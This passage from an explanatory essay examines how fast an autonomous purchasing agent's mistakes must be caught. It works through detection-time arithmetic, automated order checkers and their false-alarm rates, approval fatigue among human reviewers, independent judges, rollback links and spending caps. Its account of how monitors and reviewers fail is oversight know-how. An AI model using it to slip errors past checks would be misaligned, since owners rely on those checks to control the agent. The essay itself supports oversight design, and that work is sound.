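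For this to work, the orders must reach different people, such as customers or suppliers, who might each notice a mistake. Orders that all go to one owner's inbox don't get more attention as they multiply. Whoever notices must also realise that the mistake is being repeated, and be able to stop the agent. A platform could help by pausing an agent whose cancellations jump, much as exchanges pause trading in a stock whose price moves too fast.

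She then has to find the other 339. *Always-On Agents* recommends that every outside action keep a link to the records that justified it, so that someone who discovers a bad record can list everything that followed from it. With such links, the owner could search for every order based on the misread price list and cancel them together, instead of spending five minutes reading each order. Few systems seem ready for this, since only 27 of the 435 works in that survey offered any way to roll anything back.

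### How much faster would checking have to be?

According to the formula for *N*, the agent's owner needs a detection time of 0.6 / (1,000 × 0.002) = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, to have only 0.6 undiscovered mistakes at a time, as the assistant's employer does. No person could read 1,000 orders an hour to find mistakes that quickly, but software might be able to.

Suppose a program checks each order before it goes out, catching 90 per cent of the wrong orders and flagging 1 per cent of the correct ones. Over three days, it flags about 130 wrong orders and 720 correct ones, and misses 14 wrong orders. Reviewing the flagged orders takes 71 hours, or about three working days for three people.

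Those people would see between five and six false alarms for every real mistake, and approval fatigue might soon lead them to approve everything. Cutting false alarms to one in 1,000 would reduce the work to 17 hours, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged orders would be real mistakes. For this agent, fewer false alarms might therefore help more than a slightly higher catch rate.

The checker must not share the agent's false beliefs, whereas Citibank's three reviewers all held the same ones. Wang and colleagues' annotations suggest that an independent judge could have detected 74 per cent of the failures by reading the evidence the agents had ignored. This is an estimate, because nobody has rerun those tasks with such a judge, and it might have missed some of that evidence.

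### What a spending cap can do

A cap limits the loss from errors the checker misses. But if each order costs $20, the agent normally spends $480,000 a day, so a cap on its total daily spending would have to be at least that high and would allow a whole day of wrong orders. A cap of $500 a day for each supplier would stop the agent after 25 orders based on the misread price list, without affecting orders from other suppliers. It wouldn't help if the agent made one mistake with each of 1,000 suppliers.

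Another kind of cap applies to orders that nobody has checked yet. If the owner allows $5,000 of these, the agent can place 250 orders before it has to wait. The highest rate it can keep up is

cap / (price × time to check).

If she takes three days to check each order, the cap limits the agent to an average of about three and a half orders an hour, which defeats the purpose of having it. If a program clears each order within 15 minutes, the agent can run at its full 1,000 an hour with the same $5,000 at risk, plus about $290 every three days for the 14 mistakes that the program wrongly clears. The cap is still needed with the faster check, because without it a broken checker could leave a whole day's orders unexamined.

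The cap also has to count payments whose outcome nobody knows. Nandi and colleagues describe a $500 trip budget with $300 reserved for one task. If the owner stops that task, their system keeps the $300 reserved because a payment may already be on its way, leaving $200 for everything else. If the system released the $300 at once, a second agent could spend the full $500 while the first agent's payment went through, and the trip would cost $800.
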